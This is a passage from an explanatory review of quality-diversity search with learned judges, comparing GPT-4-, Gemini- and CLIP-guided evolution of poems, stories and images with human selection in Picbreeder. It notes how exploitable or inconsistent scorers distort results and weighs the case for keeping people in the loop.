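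The same cells gave little protection in a further test, where the scorer was easy to exploit. The program replaced the language-model judge with a measure of how close each text's vector was to the vector of a description, much as a CLIP score does for pictures. The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the description itself, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In four matched comparisons, people gave these texts average ratings between 1.3 and 2.3, and gave those from the language-model judge between 1.7 and 4.3. Each average covers only five texts, but the texts from the language-model judge were rated higher in all four comparisons.

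For poems, GPT-4 wrote the entries, sorted them into cells and marked them. Each cell combined one of five genres, such as haiku or limerick, with one of five tones, such as dark or romantic. The best marks out of 10 in each cell added up to 130 for the search, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. A version that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for filled more of the cells. It scored about the same as requesting a new poem in a random genre and tone each time, but did better than those requests with an older GPT-4. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from naming the missing kinds of poem rather than from evolution.

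### Who decides what counts as different or interesting?

Someone still has to choose the features that define the cells, and a poor choice can distort the results. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories neglected how the two characters interacted.

Quality diversity through human feedback, a method Li Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses people's judgements of similarity to learn what counts as different. The resulting cells could match human perception better, but the method would not correct errors in the quality score.

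OMNI, from the same year, goes further by using a language model to choose new tasks for a learning agent based on what people find interesting. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such a model could also propose features for the cells. A measure of interestingness learned from human text may be broader than a fixed list of features, but it is another learned score that a search can exploit.

The ASAL system applies image models to artificial life, meaning simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. Banarse and colleagues explain that it searches for interesting forms using distances calculated by CLIP and by DINOv2, another image model. These distances can measure novelty as well as similarity to a text. However, Freiberger's CLIP-fooling images suggest that a search for large distances could count visual noise as novel if the simulation can produce it.

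### Can a model replace Picbreeder's users?

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. Users could start from a picture that someone else had published, breed from it, and publish the result for others to continue. Sharing the work reduced fatigue, because a picture's ancestry could span many people's sessions even though the median session lasted only 11 generations.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site with Google's Gemini in place of its users. Each run had 2,000 sessions. In each session, Gemini chose a published picture or a random set to start from, selected parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations, and published one result. The table compares the collections on automatic measures, and higher is better for all of them.

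| Who chose | Match to 1,824 object names | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini's pictures were more recognisable than randomly selected ones but hardly more varied. It kept selecting the same pictures, so its collections contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like or fishbone-like forms. Making a quarter of its selections random made the pictures more varied but less sharp.

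In another version, each session began with one of 1,000 personality traits, such as a preference for images that evoke campfire smoke. The captions were then slightly more varied than those for the human collection. But 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to adversarial attacks. Gemini also wrote the captions and may have produced varied ones for meaningless patterns, so it seems that a learned measure of variety can be inflated too.

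Banarse and colleagues also tried to keep their three-dimensional forms varied. They decided some contests on visual complexity, using a formula called PixelScore. It takes the share of the picture that each type of part covers, raises each share to the power 0.2, and adds the results. One part filling the whole picture scores 1, while five parts covering a fifth each score about 3.6. PixelScore rewards variety only within each form, so all sixteen candidates could score highly and still look alike. That may be one reason runs still got stuck on sea urchins and spirals.

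Learned judges are fast, and they agree with people in easy cases. One of Banarse's runs, in which Gemini judged 1,600 contests, took three hours and cost about $24. Gemini's choices led to forms that the team recognised as a chicken and fly heads. Bradley's judge sorted stories about as consistently as people did, and Lehman's survey found that confidently classified objects did resemble what they were classified as. In all three cases, the judge had to recognise a named kind of thing, which is easier than predicting what people will like or find interesting.

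Scores can also be inconsistent. In a side experiment, Banarse's team asked Gemini to score forms from 0 to 1,000. One request might produce scores up to 500, while an identical request gave almost every form a zero. Such errors would do lasting harm in MAP-Elites, because a picture with one lucky score keeps its cell until another picture beats that score.

The case for keeping people in charge rests mainly on Picbreeder's results. Earle and colleagues find the human collection more diverse, refined and evocative, and they show a line of descent that leaps from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini reached a similar car through smaller steps. But the team judged the collections itself. The comparison was also uneven, because Gemini was instructed to evolve familiar objects, while Picbreeder's users followed their own interests. Hall and Yaman's experiment also supports keeping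 people in charge. It used outside judges, and only the human-guided images beat random ones, but its predictor was older.

Earle and colleagues also cite work in which evolution failed to recreate known Picbreeder images when they were the direct target. This failure can be a reason to distrust fixed goals, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a human must do the selecting, since adding quality-diversity search helped and gradient descent on a suitable network worked well.

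People and models can also share the selection. In the side experiment, Gemini scored 25 forms at a time, and the artist could overrule its choices or change the prompt. A generation took as little as 10 to 15 seconds, and the team was impressed by the resulting antler-like forms, though it did not compare them with forms made by the artist or Gemini selecting alone. Alternatively, a model can run the whole search and a person can choose from the finished collection, as happened before the Wyoming exhibition. MAP-Elites keeps only the top-scoring picture in each cell, so a better picture with a lower score may be discarded before the person sees it. Storing several pictures per cell would leave more to choose from.
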